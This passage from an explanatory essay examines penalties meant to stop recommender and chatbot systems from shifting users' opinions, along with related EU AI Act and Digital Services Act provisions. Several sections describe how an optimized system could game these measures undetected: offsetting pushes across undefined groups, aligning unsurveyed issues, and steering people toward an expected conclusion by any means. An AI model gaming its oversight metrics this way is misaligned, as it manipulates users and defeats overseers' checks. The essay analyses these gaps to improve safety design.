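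The system can also offset its pushes between groups that the designer never defined. Suppose the designer groups people only by earlier opinion, and the system pushes women's opinions up by 0.1 and men's down by 0.1. If opinions within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and men and women are equally common throughout, the pushes almost entirely cancel out in each group's distribution, as scattered nudges do across a whole population. Adding sex as a grouping variable would expose these pushes, but the system could learn to respond to another difference between users that the designer hadn't thought of, even without having a name for it.

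Alignment between issues can also go unpenalized. Suppose 1,000 people have independent preferences for green or yellow and for circles or triangles, as in Baldassarri and Gelman's example, and we group them by their earlier preference for a shape. Without the system, a random half of each group would change their preferred shape. With the system, the same number change, but they are the people whose changes make everyone who likes green prefer circles and everyone who likes yellow prefer triangles. The penalty is zero, even though the two preferences are now perfectly aligned and half the population prefers a different shape than it would have without the system.

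Grouping people by colour and shape together would catch this, but with many issues there would again be far too many combinations to survey. The penalty doesn't cover issues that nobody surveys, so a system that gains from changing opinions can change them on those issues without being penalized.

A designer who pools many simulated futures can also miss changes that happen within each one. In an example from Zhang and Mukherjee, when two people meet, both adopt the opinion of one of them, chosen at random. Every finite population eventually agrees on a single opinion, but chance determines which one. Pooled over many runs, the opinions have the same distribution as at the start. The designer therefore has to calculate the penalty in each simulated future and then average the penalties rather than the distributions.

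### Weights and legitimate persuasion

A designer who sets κ to 100 is judging that moving everyone by 0.1 is about as bad as moving each of two opposing camps one point outward. Calculation alone can't settle that judgment. The 0.1 nudge would score 0.11 with κ at 10 and 10.01 with κ at 1,000. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, say that such weights encode the platform's normative choices. Setting limits and defining groups involve similar choices about how much change to allow and which differences between people matter.

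Combining the two penalties also raises the penalty for giving accurate information. If a chatbot's accurate warning about a medicine lowers everyone's support for it by one point, the per-user part is 1 and the population part adds 100. The total of 101 is about twice the penalty for C, in which half the population swaps sides. The unsquared version gives 11, which is still eleven times the penalty for polarizing the two camps in D.

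Changing the baseline for only one part creates a different problem. Suppose careful deliberation would raise average support for a policy by one point. If the designer measures the population part from that higher average but still measures individuals from their starting positions, the squared combined penalty is lowest when the system raises everyone's support by 0.99 points. The system would then lower its penalty by bringing people to the expected conclusion by any means, as it would with a baseline taken from deliberative polls.

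A designer can avoid some of these problems by keeping the measures out of training and using them to decide which systems to investigate. Carroll and colleagues suggest flagging a recommender if the shifts it causes differ significantly from those considered safe. Reviewers could then examine a large mean shift and a large amount of churn separately, without agreeing on how to weigh one against the other, and check whether the system persuaded people with evidence or with tricks. This reduces the direct pressure on the system to learn offsetting, although a company that keeps rejecting flagged versions would still select for systems that score well. The approach also doesn't discourage harmful influence before the review.

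### Individual and collective effects in EU law

European law also treats influence on people separately from effects on public debate. The AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that this ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, materially distorts people's behaviour, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

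The ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, given in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons" and harm to either. It applies only if people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, which means comparing their decision with a baseline. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, European Parliament amendments extended the ban to effects on groups and to unintended effects.

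The harm requirement works somewhat like a threshold in a per-user penalty. A tiny nudge to each of a million people may harm none of them significantly, and it's unclear when a small shift in a population's opinions would count as significant harm to a group. The European Commission's *Recital 29* singles out harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests, which mostly concern individuals. Unlike the combined penalties, the ban also depends on the technique, so it doesn't apply to large changes of opinion caused by honest argument.

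The Digital Services Act comes closer to a population measure. It requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million EU users, to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Prighter's *Article 34* lists "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" among these risks. A platform therefore has to consider its effect on public debate even if it can't identify anyone who suffered significant harm. Neither law prescribes a formula for measuring opinion change, so a platform could use a mean shift, a Wasserstein distance or a comparison within groups as evidence in its assessment.
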